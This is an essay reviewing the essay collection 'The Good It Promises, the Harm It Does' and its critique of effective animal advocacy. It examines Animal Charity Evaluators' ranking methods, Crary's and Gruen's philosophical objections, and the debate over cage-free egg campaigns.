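# Lori Gruen and Her Co-editors' Critique of Effective Animal Advocacy and Charity Evaluators

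## What is the book, and whom does it criticise?

*The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does: Critical Essays on Effective Altruism* is a collection of essays by animal advocates and scholars, published by Oxford University Press in 2023. Its editors are Carol J. Adams, a feminist writer and activist, and the philosophers Alice Crary and Lori Gruen. They and their contributors object to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of giving money or time that do the most good. Most of the book concerns the movement's work for animals. Both the critics and the people they criticise want far fewer animals to suffer on farms, but they disagree about which organisations should get the money and who is in a position to decide.

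### Effective altruism and its work for animals

Effective altruism took shape in the late 2000s around GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, and a group of philosophers at Oxford. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, names Toby Ord and William MacAskill as the founders and says their first concerns were poverty in the global South and the treatment of animals on factory farms. The movement advises someone who has decided to give away a tenth of their salary to ask which charity will achieve most with it, which may mean buying malaria nets for strangers rather than a roof for the local community centre. Much of this reasoning comes from consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it has the best consequences, although some effective altruists deny that their project depends on it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It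 Does*, cites estimates of 7,400 active members and $46 billion in pledges. Both figures predate November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, wiping out one of the largest pledges.

Effective animal advocacy is the part of the movement that applies this approach to animals, mainly farmed ones. Its funders have backed two main strategies, according to the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who defends EA in *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*. One is the corporate welfare campaign, which presses companies to improve conditions for farmed animals, for example by buying only cage-free eggs. The other is investment in meat substitutes. Neither strategy includes much support for farmed animal sanctuaries, which give lifelong care to animals rescued from farming. A promise from one supermarket chain can affect millions of hens, while a sanctuary may house a few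 hundred animals, and much of the dispute is about how much that difference should matter.

Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), a US non-profit founded in 2012, advises donors on which animal charities to support. Its staff spend several months each year evaluating charities, then recommend a few for two years at a time. ACE's *Announcing our 2025 Charity Recommendations* (2025) lists one newcomer, Animal Welfare Observatory in Spain, which presses companies to end the worst forms of confinement for chickens and fishes. ACE also runs a fund for the charities it recommends. The fund paid out $821,224 in August 2025 and $1,897,538 in February 2026, according to ACE's *Recommended Charity Fund* (2026).

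Larger sums come from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that most of the book's readers would have known as Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving (2025) announced the new name on 18 November 2025. It began as a project inside GiveWell, and its largest funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. One grant listed under its old name gave $1.3 million over two years to Compassion in World Farming's US branch, to help companies carry out their pledges on cage-free eggs and broiler chickens. That grant is nearly half of what ACE's fund paid out in the two rounds above. When a critic writes that "EA" has cut off a group's money, the decision may have been made by ACE, by Coefficient Giving, or by a private donor influenced by the movement's ideas.

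### The editors

Adams became known for *The Sexual Politics of Meat* (1990), on the links between meat eating and the domination of women. She works in the ethics of care, a feminist approach to ethics that starts from relationships, attention to particular individuals and responsibility for them. Her chapter discusses Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation* and later became a leading advocate of EA. Singer paid for his mother's care when she had Alzheimer's disease, and told an interviewer in 1999 that this was "probably not the best use" of his money. Adams thinks he was right to pay because he had a responsibility to his mother. In Adams's reading, his theory left him unable to acknowledge that responsibility.

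Pettigrew's answer to this is good but incomplete. Nursing care in the UK costs about £800 a week, or some £200,000 over five years, and effective altruists estimate that the same money would prevent the deaths of fifty children. Someone who also sympathises with those children has reason to be uneasy, and isn't being cold. Pettigrew adds that when wealthy people care only for those close to them, who are mostly wealthy too, they help to keep inequality in place. But he concedes that a utilitarian can never promise unreserved care to anyone, and that in a world this unequal, occasions for breaking such a promise come up all the time.

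Crary, who teaches at the New School for Social Research in New York, has worked out the philosophical case in the most detail. She set it out in a June 2020 talk, *Letter to a Young Philosopher*, starting with the institutional critique, which is the objection that effective altruism treats symptoms and neglects the institutions that cause suffering. Part of the problem is measurability bias, the tendency to favour projects whose results are easy to measure over projects that may matter more. A method designed to detect the short-term effect of one action will tend to miss the effect of many coordinated actions on a law or an industry. Effective altruists usually reply that they can accept all this and start counting institutional change among the consequences. Crary thinks this reply succeeds, as far as it goes.

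Crary's own objection is more basic and concerns how people come to know what matters. Effective altruists try to reason as if from no particular standpoint. Crary holds that values are real features of the world but that only someone with the right sensitivity can recognise them, much as people recognise racist or sexist abuse for what it is only if they have some sense of the suffering it causes. In her view, an evaluator who sets those responses aside to be impartial cannot understand a social movement, let alone grade it. Crary also concludes that the phrase "most good" is empty. She argues that justice sometimes requires people to do something other than improve welfare, and she denies that the result is then worse in any meaningful sense.

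If Crary is right, better data will not fix EA. But her view of moral knowledge may not justify rejecting ranking. A donor with perfectly trained sensibilities would still not have enough money for every deserving applicant, and Crary does not explain in the talk how that donor should choose among them.

Gruen is a professor of philosophy at Wesleyan University in Connecticut, where she co-founded the animal studies programme. She has been an activist for most of her life. In a 2022 interview for VINE Sanctuary, a farmed animal refuge in Vermont, she recalled going vegan in the late 1970s after a philosophy class taught her how people treat animals. In the early 1980s, police arrested her and four others at the University of Arizona's medical centre during a protest against experiments on greyhounds. She then left graduate school for about six years of activist work in Washington. She and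 Adams edited *Ecofeminism*, a collection on feminism, animals and the environment.

Gruen's best-known idea in animal ethics, entangled empathy, grew out of her disappointment with abstract arguments. Utilitarians such as Singer argue from suffering. Others, such as the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, argue that an animal's life matters to the animal and that no benefit to others can justify taking it. In *What Motivates Us to Change What We Eat?*, Gruen finds both kinds of argument powerful but thinks neither has changed much for billions of animals. She cites a survey of professors in five US states by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. In it, 60 per cent of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other fields. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last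 evening meal, about the same as the 38 per cent for the whole sample. Gruen's explanation is that abstract arguments cut people off from the relationships that make them care about anything.

In *Entangled Empathy*, Gruen describes a kind of caring perception focused on another's experience of well-being. It begins with recognising that people already have relationships with other animals, for example by eating them, and that most of these relationships are bad. People then use both reasoning and feeling to work out what a particular animal's situation is like for that animal, while staying ready to find that they are wrong. Finally, they try to improve the relationship. Generalisations are suspect on this view, and Gruen told VINE's interviewer that someone asked what cows want should ask which cows.

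Gruen's own example is Emma, a young chimpanzee who sought her out when they first met and changed how she thought about every other chimpanzee, including those she would never know. But the relationship need not be close. In her view, people who buy margarine or shampoo made with palm oil are in a relationship with the orangutans whose forests the palm oil industry has destroyed.

The philosopher Myisha Cherry, who largely shares Gruen's outlook, doubts that this solves the problem of motivation. In *What an [En]tangled Web We Weave* (2017), she points out that if reflection were enough to move people, the world would be better than it is. Someone who notices a bad relationship with a horse will act only if she already cares about horses and about the quality of the relationship, and does not discount relationships at a distance. The objection is awkward for Gruen, since failure to motivate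 was her own complaint against Singer and Korsgaard.

The orangutans raise a harder question for a dispute about charities than Emma does. If people's relationships extend as far as orangutans, every shopper has bad relationships with an enormous number of animals, and entangled empathy provides no order for repairing them. Effective altruists would say that providing this order is the purpose of their work.

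### From a conversation in Miami to a book

The book began at an animal law and policy summit in Miami in February 2020. By Crary's account, given four months later, a casual conversation there drew in sanctuary managers, directors of non-profits that fight factory farming, vegan educators, people who ran anti-racist programmes on health and food, and some academics. Several of the activists complained that giving based on EA's principles had deprived them of significant funding, or that the threat of losing funding had pushed them into programmes at odds with their missions. The group agreed that EA was damaging animal advocacy. One person suggested an edited volume, and another proposed that each of them write a letter, as if to an effective altruist, explaining what was wrong.

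In the talk, Crary named no donors and gave no sums, so her account is good evidence of a shared grievance but much weaker evidence of how much money moved. The editors retell the story in their introduction. EcoLit Books' *Book Review* summarises the complaints there that donors had told sanctuaries that feeding and housing animals was an "ineffective" form of advocacy, and that local food projects had lost out to efforts to reform the food industry. Crary's letter became an essay, *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, in the journal *Radical Philosophy* in 2021, and then a chapter of the book.

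The book has a foreword by the Oxford political theorist Amia Srinivasan, seventeen chapters and a coda by the editors. Srinivasan complains that effective altruists treat the long history of liberation movements as something to correct rather than learn from. The contributors who run or helped to found sanctuaries include Kathy Stevens, Rachel McCrystal and pattrice jones, who conducted the VINE interview with Gruen. Brenda Sanders organises vegan festivals and workshops in Black communities. Other chapters come from campaigners against factory farming and from Michele Simon, a critic of the food industry. The academics include a theologian, a historian of American wildlife conservation and several philosophers. Many of the contributors compete for grants in the field they describe, so they know it at first hand but also have something to gain if donors change their minds.

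Reviewers differ on how much of *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* is about animals. Pettigrew and Chappell both treat the whole volume as a critique of the part of EA that works on animals. The philosopher Daniel Weltman puts eleven of its seventeen chapters under animal ethics. Seven of these deal entirely with EA's approach to animal charities, and the other four use its animal work to make a broader criticism, for example about racism or about harm in the global South. The remaining six chapters range more widely, over capitalism, consequentialism and reform versus revolution. Weltman notes that hardly any contributors discuss malaria nets or the rest of EA's aid to people alive now. The coda discusses longtermism, but only in broad terms. Longtermism is the view that the interests of the vast number of beings who may live in the future should weigh heavily in what people do today.

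### What the editors claim

The editors' central claim, which Chappell quotes from their introduction, is that effective altruists act on their principles in ways that "support some of the very social structures that cause suffering". They add that this undermines the attempt to do the most good. Chappell objects that the second claim does not follow from the first. Donors might do the most good while supporting a structure that causes some suffering, if the alternatives are worse or if replacing it would cost too much. He is right, so the editors need empirical evidence that the harm done by supporting, say, a large egg producer's move to cage-free barns outweighs the benefit to the hens.

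The editors also complain that effective altruists work from the top down, whereas many liberation movements insist on "starting with the voices of the oppressed". This principle is hard to apply to animal advocacy, because advocates can't ask animals what they think of a campaign. Pettigrew observes that advocates can at least ask the people their campaigns affect, who often know what will work where they live. But factory farm workers, if asked, might want safer jobs and no closures, which is not what animal advocates in either camp are aiming for.

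On 12 December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, the editors took their case to a wider public in a post on Oxford University Press's blog, *The predictably grievous harms of Effective Altruism*. It opens with the scandal surrounding FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one of EA's most prominent donors, and then lists harms unrelated to cryptocurrency. The editors write that effective altruists ignore groups that provide healthy vegan food in poor neighbourhoods, because EA's metrics cannot capture what such groups achieve, and regard caring for animals in sanctuaries as a bad use of funds. They also write that when effective altruists pay for an "effective" organisation to expand into another country, this encourages a kind of colonialism, in which outsiders push aside community groups that know the place.

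An effective altruist could accept the complaint about food projects without changing their principles, because EA already requires donors to fund those projects if they change more diets per dollar than a corporate campaign does. Many effective altruists would agree that the complaint about sanctuaries describes their view, but would see no reason to apologise for it. In Oxford Public Philosophy's *A Review of 'The Good it Promises, The Harm it Does'*, Wyatt Radzin applies the same distinction to the whole book, separating internal criticisms, that EA fails by its own standard, from external ones, that the standard is wrong. The contributors often blur this distinction. Weltman found that in the chapters on Esther, a rescued pig, and Fred, a goat who escaped, they sometimes defend spending on such animals as effective and sometimes reject effectiveness as the test.

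## Can animal charities be ranked by how much good they do?

Calling a charity ineffective implies a comparison. In effective animal advocacy, Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) makes many of the public comparisons, and its procedure explains much about which kinds of work are rated highly.

### How ACE arrives at its list

ACE's *How We Evaluate Charities* describes the aim as finding a few outstanding places to give. ACE doesn't try to rate every animal charity, and most never receive a rating.

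ACE first compares causes by how many animals a problem affects, how easy progress looks and how little money it already receives. About 40.5 billion land animals and 125 billion fishes are alive on farms at any moment, more than 99 per cent of all domesticated animals. ACE therefore concentrates on farmed animals, with wild animals as its other priority, and does not evaluate dog and cat shelters. Shelters already receive a very large share of American donations to animals, and ACE suspects that donors have funded the cheapest ways of helping pets.

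Charities then apply. Vince Mak (2026) reports in *Announcing the Charities Under Evaluation in 2026* that 28 passed the first screening that year. The screening includes a minimum revenue, as a sign that a charity could absorb the money a recommendation brings, so a small community group can be excluded before its results are examined. ACE's staff examine each remaining charity's theory of change, meaning its account of how its activities help animals, and make rough estimates of cost-effectiveness. They also use a weighted model to score the country, the species and the type of work. After several rounds of discussion and voting, six charities went forward.

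ACE's *Evaluation Criteria* sets out the three criteria that it used for full evaluations in 2025: impact, room for more funding, and organisational health. For impact, staff judge how convincing the theory of change is, then divide the benefit of selected programmes by their cost. The unit of benefit is the suffering-adjusted day, roughly a day of intense pain. In outline, the sum is:

suffering-adjusted days averted per dollar = (animals affected × pain averted per animal × share of the change due to the charity) ÷ cost

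Estimating "pain averted per animal" requires several judgements. ACE adjusts the figure for the intensity of the pain, the probability that the species is sentient, and the species' capacity for pain and pleasure relative to other species. It also gives less weight to benefits further in the future, because they are less certain. If the plausible estimates differ by orders of magnitude, ACE abandons suffering-adjusted days and counts intermediate outcomes, such as people reached or papers published. It admits that these counts are much less useful for comparing charities.

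The weights given to different intensities of pain could alone change the order of the list. A commenter on *Announcing ACE's 2025 charity recommendations* calculated that the model gives 45 per cent weight to the assumption that excruciating pain is only about seven times as bad as "hurtful" pain. On that assumption, seven hours of hurtful pain are as bad as one hour of severe burns or torture, and the commenter could not see how anyone would be indifferent between the two. A higher multiple would favour charities that prevent brief agony at slaughter over charities that relieve months of discomfort in a shed.

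Staff then estimate how much extra money the charity could use effectively over the next two years, and survey its employees about how it treats them.

ACE has changed how it uses numbers several times. Its reports from 2014 to 2016 gave pessimistic, realistic and optimistic estimates, which it replaced with ranges in 2017. It later moved towards qualitative comparisons, then towards scores from 1 to 7. In 2024 it returned to direct estimates of suffering averted per dollar, using a system borrowed from the charity incubator Ambitious Impact, and added the formal analysis of theories of change.

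### Crary's count, repeated

Crary supports her claim that this kind of method favours welfare reform by counting the groups that ACE rated "top" or "standout" for 2019. Eight of the nine worked on farmed animals, the possible exception being Faunalytics, which does research for advocates. In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, Crary classes six of the eight as mainly concerned with welfare improvements within industrial farming. She describes the other two as focused more on structural transformation: the Good Food Institute, which promotes meat substitutes, and Sociedade Vegetariana Brasileira, a Brazilian vegetarian society.

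The classification is defensible but rough. Toni Adleberg (2018), then ACE's research director, estimated that the Humane League, one of her six, spent 49 per cent of its budget on corporate outreach in 2017. Much of the rest went on grassroots and online outreach. Two other contributors to the book might object to her label for the Good Food Institute. Elan Abrell's chapter is called "The Empty Promises of Cultured Meat", and Michele Simon uses hers to attack alternative proteins as a private solution to a public problem.

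ACE had eight recommended charities in November 2026 (ACE, *The Greatest Needs Fund Matching Challenge*, 2026). Seven work on farmed animals, and the eighth, Wild Animal Initiative, supports research into the welfare of wild animals. Four of the seven are chiefly welfare groups: The Humane League, Animal Welfare Observatory, Shrimp Welfare Project and Çiftlik Hayvanlarını Koruma Derneği in Türkiye. Sociedade Vegetariana Brasileira is still on the list, and a newcomer, Greener by Default, persuades hospitals, stadiums and universities to make plant-based meals the default. Sinergia Animal does both kinds of work. Welfare groups make up 57 per cent of the seven if Sinergia is not counted as one and 71 per cent if it is, compared with Crary's 75 per cent. Classifying one charity differently moves the share by 14 points, so I would not call this a trend.

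The charities that lost their status are better evidence of measurability bias. *Announcing the animal charities under evaluation in 2025* (2025) names six whose status was about to expire. Shrimp Welfare Project, The Humane League and Wild Animal Initiative kept theirs. The three that lost it were Faunalytics; Legal Impact for Chickens, which brings lawsuits; and New Roots Institute, which trains advocates.

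ACE's *Considered Charities 2025* gives the reasons. ACE found little evidence that Faunalytics' research made advocates more effective. It expected the lawsuits to be very cost-effective, but had low confidence in the calculation because the group had no past wins to judge by. It could not tell whether New Roots' fellowship made people much stronger advocates in the long run. In 2026 ACE did not re-evaluate another recommended charity, Good Food Fund. Mak explains that this was partly because ACE now wants "more measurable shifts in outcomes" from charities in unpredictable environments.

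Critics would expect such a method to undervalue work like research, litigation and training. ACE itself says that its calculations are poorly suited to shifts in public attitudes and changes to whole systems, and that it often has to "exclude less tangible effects". Still, a charity with little evidence of success may have had little success. Wild Animal Initiative is also an exception. ACE found the reasoning behind its work robust and recommended the group, although nobody can yet count the animals who will benefit from a young science.

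### A sanctuary, a chicken campaign and a change of diet

David Clough, a theologian who contributed to the book, asks how a donor could compare three projects. The first is a sanctuary where formerly farmed animals live out their lives. The second is a campaign for more enrichment in broiler chicken sheds, which would help far more animals but change each life less. The third promotes plant-based diets, which could reduce demand for all animal products, though it might be hard to show that any particular campaign had done so. Clough thinks effective altruists take the one feature they can measure and present it as effectiveness.

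The best-known figure for the second project comes from Saulius Šimčikas of the research group Rethink Priorities, who estimated in 2019 that corporate campaigns affect between 9 and 120 years of chicken life per dollar. "Affect" here covers any improvement, however slight. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that a sanctuary spends $1,000 a year on a pig. At the low end of the estimate, the same money spent on campaigns would affect 9,000 chicken-years. ACE's 2017 model assumed that a cage-free policy improved a hen's welfare by about 5 per cent. If improving a year in a broiler shed does a twentieth as much good as providing a year in a sanctuary, the $1,000 spent on campaigns does as much good as 450 sanctuary years.

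The ratio of 450 to 1 would still be large if half the companies had broken their promises, or if a year of a pig's life counted for ten times as much as a year of a chicken's. But it leaves out the benefit that Clough cares about most. People who visit a sanctuary meet animals as individuals, and some may never see farming in the same way again. If a few of them go on to change a law or run a large campaign, the sanctuary could do as much good. Clough gives no reason to think this happens often, and his argument is partly that nobody could measure it. I don't think donors should assume that this unknown benefit outweighs the large known difference.

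How much good a charity does by trying to change diets depends heavily on its method. In a 2017 review, ACE estimated that leafleting had a slightly harmful effect, close to zero. Attempts to persuade individuals have a discouraging record in general. The share of American adults who never eat meat has stayed around 1 per cent since the mid-1990s. Changing what institutions serve looks more promising. ACE rated the Brazilian society's work with institutions as relatively cost-effective, but noted a risk that people who give up beef will eat more chicken, which would cause more animals to suffer.

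ACE was less sure about Better Food Foundation, an American group that promotes plant-based defaults, because most of its recent impact came from a single win. The group's director, Jennifer Channin, co-wrote a chapter of the book. In *ACE Review Validates Plant-Based Default Strategy* (2025), she welcomed the calculations but said they captured only a fraction of the strategy's past and future impact.

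Ranking charities also requires deciding what to add up. The philosopher Vera Flocke argues that maximising total animal welfare could favour building more factory farms. This follows only if the animals' lives contain more good than bad. If reforms made broiler chickens' lives slightly more good than bad, every additional shed would raise the total, and a donor who cared only about the total should want more sheds. Someone who thinks these lives contain far more bad than good would conclude from the same principle that there should be fewer.

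ACE's unit, the suffering-adjusted day, avoids the problem because it measures only suffering, so another shed always counts as making things worse. But it has the odd effect of giving sanctuaries no credit for an animal's years of contentment beyond the pain those years replace, so a pig who was never born scores as well as one who lives happily to old age.

### Is "most good" an empty phrase?

Clough worries that the calculations omit some things, and Crary thinks that better calculations could not include them. Crary's argument starts from measurability bias. In 2019 ACE explained that it was more confident in its assessments of the short-term impact of welfare work than in those of the long-term impact of systems change. She infers that such a method will neglect the political conditions that keep meat companies profitable.

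Defenders usually reply that effective altruists can count institutional change too. Crary quotes the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer, who suggest using history and social, political and economic theory to assess efforts that trials cannot measure.

Crary replies that causal effects are the wrong standard for judging a social movement. A movement tries to change the norms a society lives by, and its effects belong to "the unpredictable realm of politics" rather than following causal laws alone. On her view of moral knowledge, an impartial evaluator cannot understand those norms. She draws on feminist and anti-racist thinkers who argue that supposedly neutral ideals of equality or freedom look neutral only to an elite. She therefore thinks the evaluators' preference for short-term effects cannot be fixed. In her view, they stick to simple interventions because their picture of morality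 is plausible only in those cases.

Her dismissal of "most good" relies on the Oxford philosopher Philippa Foot, who held that concern for others' welfare is one aim within morality, not an outside standard for judging everything else. If Foot is right, an act of justice that reduces welfare need not leave things morally worse, and there is no single scale for ranking all actions.

Many effective altruists would reply that they never needed such a scale. Richard Yetter Chappell defends a weaker view called beneficentrism, which holds that promoting the general welfare is deeply important and should be among a person's central projects. People who hold this view can also believe in rights, or in goods other than welfare. Crary anticipates part of this reply. She sets aside whether effective altruists have to be consequentialists and instead criticizes the idea of moral reflection from no standpoint.

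But she grants that it makes sense to talk about good states of affairs when we are pursuing other people's well-being. I think this concedes more than she acknowledges. A donor who has decided to spend $1,000 on relieving the pain of farmed animals is pursuing the well-being of others, and can ask which charity will relieve more pain. That comparison doesn't settle whether justice required the donor to use the money for something else first.

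Unpredictability does not rule out estimates either. ACE forecasts the results of lawsuits and research programmes, perhaps badly, and says how unsure it is. Crary also makes causal forecasts. She thinks welfare reforms might hasten the end of industrial farming or help perpetuate it, and that only efforts informed by an understanding of capitalism have a chance of being "more than accidentally effective". If political effects are too different from ordinary ones for ACE to estimate, it is hard to see how she can be confident about which efforts have a chance.

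Emre Kaplan, who works for an animal advocacy group funded by ACE, thinks measurability bias is the strongest criticism in the book. He cites an example William MacAskill has used, the activist Henry Spira's campaign against experiments on cats at the American Museum of Natural History in New York. The campaign directly helped perhaps a dozen cats, and no calculation of marginal cost-effectiveness would have justified it, but it gave the animal movement an early victory and a great deal of momentum.

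Kaplan objects that the authors then jump from the fact that some effects can't be measured to support for their own favourite projects. Clough openly does something similar when he tells donors to start from their own commitments and look for a good project rather than the best one. But he also warns that people are drawn to pandas and overlook animals in sheds, which is a reason to distrust those commitments. The Spira case is also largely inconclusive, because advocates have since made many symbolic gestures that achieved little, and a corporate campaign that beats a large company creates momentum too.

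### Critics who want better rankings

Some of the most damaging criticism of ACE has come from people who support ranking charities. John Halstead, a researcher and former ACE intern, argued in 2018 that ACE's work gave donors little reason to believe its recommended charities improved animals' lives at all.

Some of his examples are embarrassing. One old report estimated, in its optimistic case, that an undercover investigation turned 2.8 per cent of the people it reached into vegetarians or vegans. Each investigation reached about nine million people, which implies some 250,000 converts. The charity Animal Equality was carrying out 20 investigations a year, so it alone would have produced five million converts annually. Elsewhere, ACE assumed that humane education was about five times as effective as leafleting. When it later decided that leafleting did slight harm, it kept the multiplier,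 so humane education was modelled as five times as harmful as leafleting.

Halstead was more concerned about corporate campaigns, because ACE's recommendations depended heavily on them. ACE's report on these campaigns used a single computer model from 2006, which he considered badly flawed, to estimate the welfare effects of cage-free housing. ACE explained the 5 per cent improvement in one sentence. It also relied on the charities' own claims about which corporate policies they had won, then applied an arbitrary discount, without asking the companies or other outsiders whether the charities had caused the change.

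Adleberg conceded much of this. She agreed that the older reports fell short of ACE's standards and promised to archive four of them within days. On causation, she said that staff searched the news, but that companies seldom mentioned animal charities when they announced a policy and probably would not explain their decisions if asked. She later added that there were important exceptions. Her main defence was that Halstead had misunderstood how ACE worked. She said that cost-effectiveness estimates played "a very small role" beside its other criteria, and that the estimates alone might give little reason to think the charities helped animals.

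This answer is hard to reconcile with Crary's description of an evaluator driven by metrics, but it isn't reassuring. If the estimates counted for so little, donors needed to know how ACE compared a corporate campaign with a vegetarian society, and the other criteria did not obviously explain this. ACE now publishes a spreadsheet that includes each charity's counterfactual effect and share of the credit, and it consults outsiders about the most important figures, but it still cannot verify every value a charity reports.

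By 2022, critics within EA were complaining that ACE had become too generous. When a review called a charity less cost-effective "relative to other charities", ACE meant charities running similar programmes, but this was explained in the small print and an ordinary donor would not have guessed it. A vegan pledge scheme could therefore be "highly effective" because it did better than leafleting, even if a corporate campaign spared animals far more suffering for the same money. On this view, ACE had once overrated welfare reforms and had responded to criticism by treating nearly every approach as about equally promising. This is nearly the opposite of Crary's charge, though it concerns a later period.

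Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, reviews charity evaluators. It reviewed ACE in 2023, and that year it independently recommended The Humane League because none of the evaluators it relied on had done so. ACE had recommended The Humane League in 2023, so Giving What We Can was not relying on ACE's list.

GWWC reviewed ACE again in 2024. Its main objection was that ACE put too little emphasis on what additional donations would achieve. ACE mostly assessed existing programmes, but a new donation might fund something else. *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators* lists some of the changes ACE planned, such as assessing how far charities set their own priorities by cost-effectiveness, which became part of ACE's 2025 method.

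Giving What We Can was confident enough to recommend only one of ACE's two programmes, Movement Grants, according to *GWWC's 2025 charity recommendations*. Movement Grants makes small grants, often to new groups in places with few advocates. ACE has said that it cannot make meaningful cost-effectiveness estimates for many of those projects, and relies instead on signs such as whether an applicant's plan makes sense.

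## Do campaigns for better farm conditions weaken or prop up factory farming?

A hen in a conventional battery cage has less floor space than a sheet of office paper. When a supermarket chain promises to sell only cage-free eggs, its suppliers have to keep hens in large sheds or tiered aviaries, where the birds can walk, perch and lay in a nest. Most of these hens still never go outdoors, and producers still kill them when their laying declines. Supporters of corporate welfare campaigns see this change as a gain for millions of animals, but several contributors to the book think it helps keep the egg industry in business.

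### Gruen on reform and revolution

Gruen's chapter, "The Change We Need", takes its framework from a dispute among German socialists in the late 1890s. Eduard Bernstein argued that socialists could achieve their ends through gradual improvements within capitalism, and Rosa Luxemburg accused him of abandoning the revolution. Pettigrew, in his *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, treats this framing as one part of the institutional critique. On this view, effective altruists are in Bernstein's position, and their improvements help the existing system last. According to Weltman, Gruen concludes that EA is on the wrong side of the divide.

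Gruen argues that EA cannot acknowledge injustice as bad. She cites William MacAskill's prediction that effective altruists would be unlikely to focus on correcting an injustice if they could do more good overall by doing something else. But effective altruists can give injustice lower priority and still think it is bad, just as a hospital can treat a heart attack before a broken arm without denying that broken arms are bad. MacAskill's remark does imply that injustice doesn't automatically take priority, and he and Gruen disagree about that.

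When Gruen and Crary discussed their book *Animal Crisis* on the podcast *Species Unite* (*S8. E15*), Elizabeth Novogratz asked whether they were really against giving hens more room. Gruen said that such reforms reduce each animal's suffering slightly and total suffering by a lot. She still opposed cage-free campaigns because she thinks they strengthen "the global system of animal exploitation". She found it heartbreaking to learn that cages no longer used on American farms were going to countries just starting to build factory farms. Crary added that companies can turn a welfare promise into advertising by telling shoppers that buying the product is an ethical choice.

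Gruen gave no figures for the trade in old cages. If the trade is large, that is a good reason to change the campaigns but a weaker reason to end them. Unlike a pledge limited to the United States, one that covers a company's suppliers everywhere would leave fewer buyers for second-hand cages.

Gruen deliberately offers no blueprint for the change she wants. She told Novogratz that the present system limits what people can imagine, much as some feminists think nobody can work out what women want until patriarchy has gone. Gruen thinks people should first learn to see how the same companies harm animals, slaughterhouse workers and indebted contract farmers. Literature, art and film can help them imagine other ways of living. The change would come from movements built on mutual aid and solidarity, in a process she described as largely improvisation. She does not expect it to come from the courts.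 She thinks the lawyers who tried to free Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, by having her recognised as a legal person were bound to lose because the system of rights exists to exclude animals.

Luxemburg's views give little support to opponents of cage-free campaigns. She wanted socialists to fight for reforms, which she called the means to a revolutionary aim, and she attacked Bernstein for dropping that aim. An advocate who followed her example could campaign against cages while saying openly that no egg farming is acceptable. The contrast between reform and revolution therefore doesn't show that cage-free reforms make it harder to end egg farming, and Gruen needs separate evidence for that claim.

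### What working with egg companies does to advocates

"Animal Advocacy's Stockholm Syndrome", by Andrew deCoriolis, Aaron Gross, Joseph Tuminello, Steve Gross and Jennifer Channin, gives a more specific account of the harm. Its title likens advocates to hostages who come to sympathise with their captors, and Weltman summarises the charge as collusion with factory farming. A group that wants a company to sign an agreement has to ask for something the company can grant, and afterwards it has an interest in presenting the result as a victory. Over time, its staff may come to treat a slightly better factory farm as the goal.

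Activists were making this complaint before effective altruism existed. Tribe of Heart, which makes films about animals, described a meeting in April 2005 between an advocacy group and producers of cage-free eggs. A senior member of the group's staff, who reportedly attended, dismissed the idea of a conflict of interest because every major industry body saw the group as "a huge threat". That doesn't rule out a conflict of interest, because an industry body may fear a campaign that some of its members welcome. Producers who already sell cage-free eggs gain when their competitors have to rebuild their sheds.

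The chapter's best argument is about countries where factory farms have not yet taken over. It describes a conscientious middle-class shopper in an Indian city. It argues that the difference between a cage-free egg and a standard factory-farmed egg is minor compared with how much both differ from an egg laid by a traditional, free-roaming flock. The shopper cannot see this because the animal protection groups she trusts direct her to the cage-free egg. A campaign that improves on the worst system in the United States could thus promote industrial farming where many hens have never lived in a shed.

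The effect of a cage-free campaign depends on what the shopper would otherwise buy. If traditional eggs are on sale near her home, the campaign may lead her to a worse product. If nearly all the eggs in her city already come from caged hens, and village flocks could not supply millions of people, the cage-free egg may be the best one she can get. A donor would need to know what shoppers in each city would otherwise buy before paying for a campaign there, and a total of hens affected does not include that information. This is a reason not to run the same campaign everywhere, and effective altruists have good reason to accept it. Simone de Lima has similar worries about the campaigns in Brazil.

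Elan Abrell and Michele Simon extend the complaint about collaboration to meat substitutes. Abrell criticizes cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells, and Simon criticizes "alternative proteins" in general. According to Weltman, both object to partnerships with meat companies and to the work of the Good Food Institute. Weltman notes that their case is mainly empirical and that they may not disagree with EA's principles. Simon points out that rising sales of plant-based burgers do not show that people are eating less meat, since the burgers may replace beans or other plant foods. Meat producers own some of the brands, so the profits can help keep their main business going. Oxford Public Philosophy's reviewer Wyatt Radzin adds the example of a family with one vegetarian child. If Burger King sells a meat-free burger, the family can eat there and the others order beef, when they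 might all have eaten pasta at another restaurant.

### How much better off are the hens?

This dispute often mixes three claims: that reforms do little for animals, that they make animal products more acceptable, and that they take effort away from larger change. Gruen rejects the first, at least when the animals' gains are added up, but other opponents of the campaigns accept it. In January 2026 PETA (2026) published endorsements of its white paper on the suffering of hens. One endorser, the veterinarian Crystal Heath, wrote that cage-free campaigns had left "the core harms of egg production intact". Another praised the paper for demolishing the "myth" that cage-free housing offers ethically meaningful advantages.

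In *Laying hen mortality in different indoor housing systems* (2021), Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Elsa Negro-Calduch and Wladimir Alonso pooled records from about 6,000 commercial flocks in 16 countries. They found that deaths in aviaries had fallen as farmers gained experience with them, and that in recent years caged and cage-free hens had died at similar rates. Death rates had often been higher in cage-free flocks, which was a strong argument for cages. Cage-free housing is now much easier to defend, since the hens gain room to move and a place to nest without a higher risk of death.

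However, a death rate does not measure how a hen feels while she is alive. Hens in aviaries often break their breastbones, and peck and injure each other. Hatcheries that supply cage-free farms generally kill male chicks, as other hatcheries do. Heath is right if the core harms are killing and use, but not if they include keeping a hen for a year or more where she cannot spread her wings.

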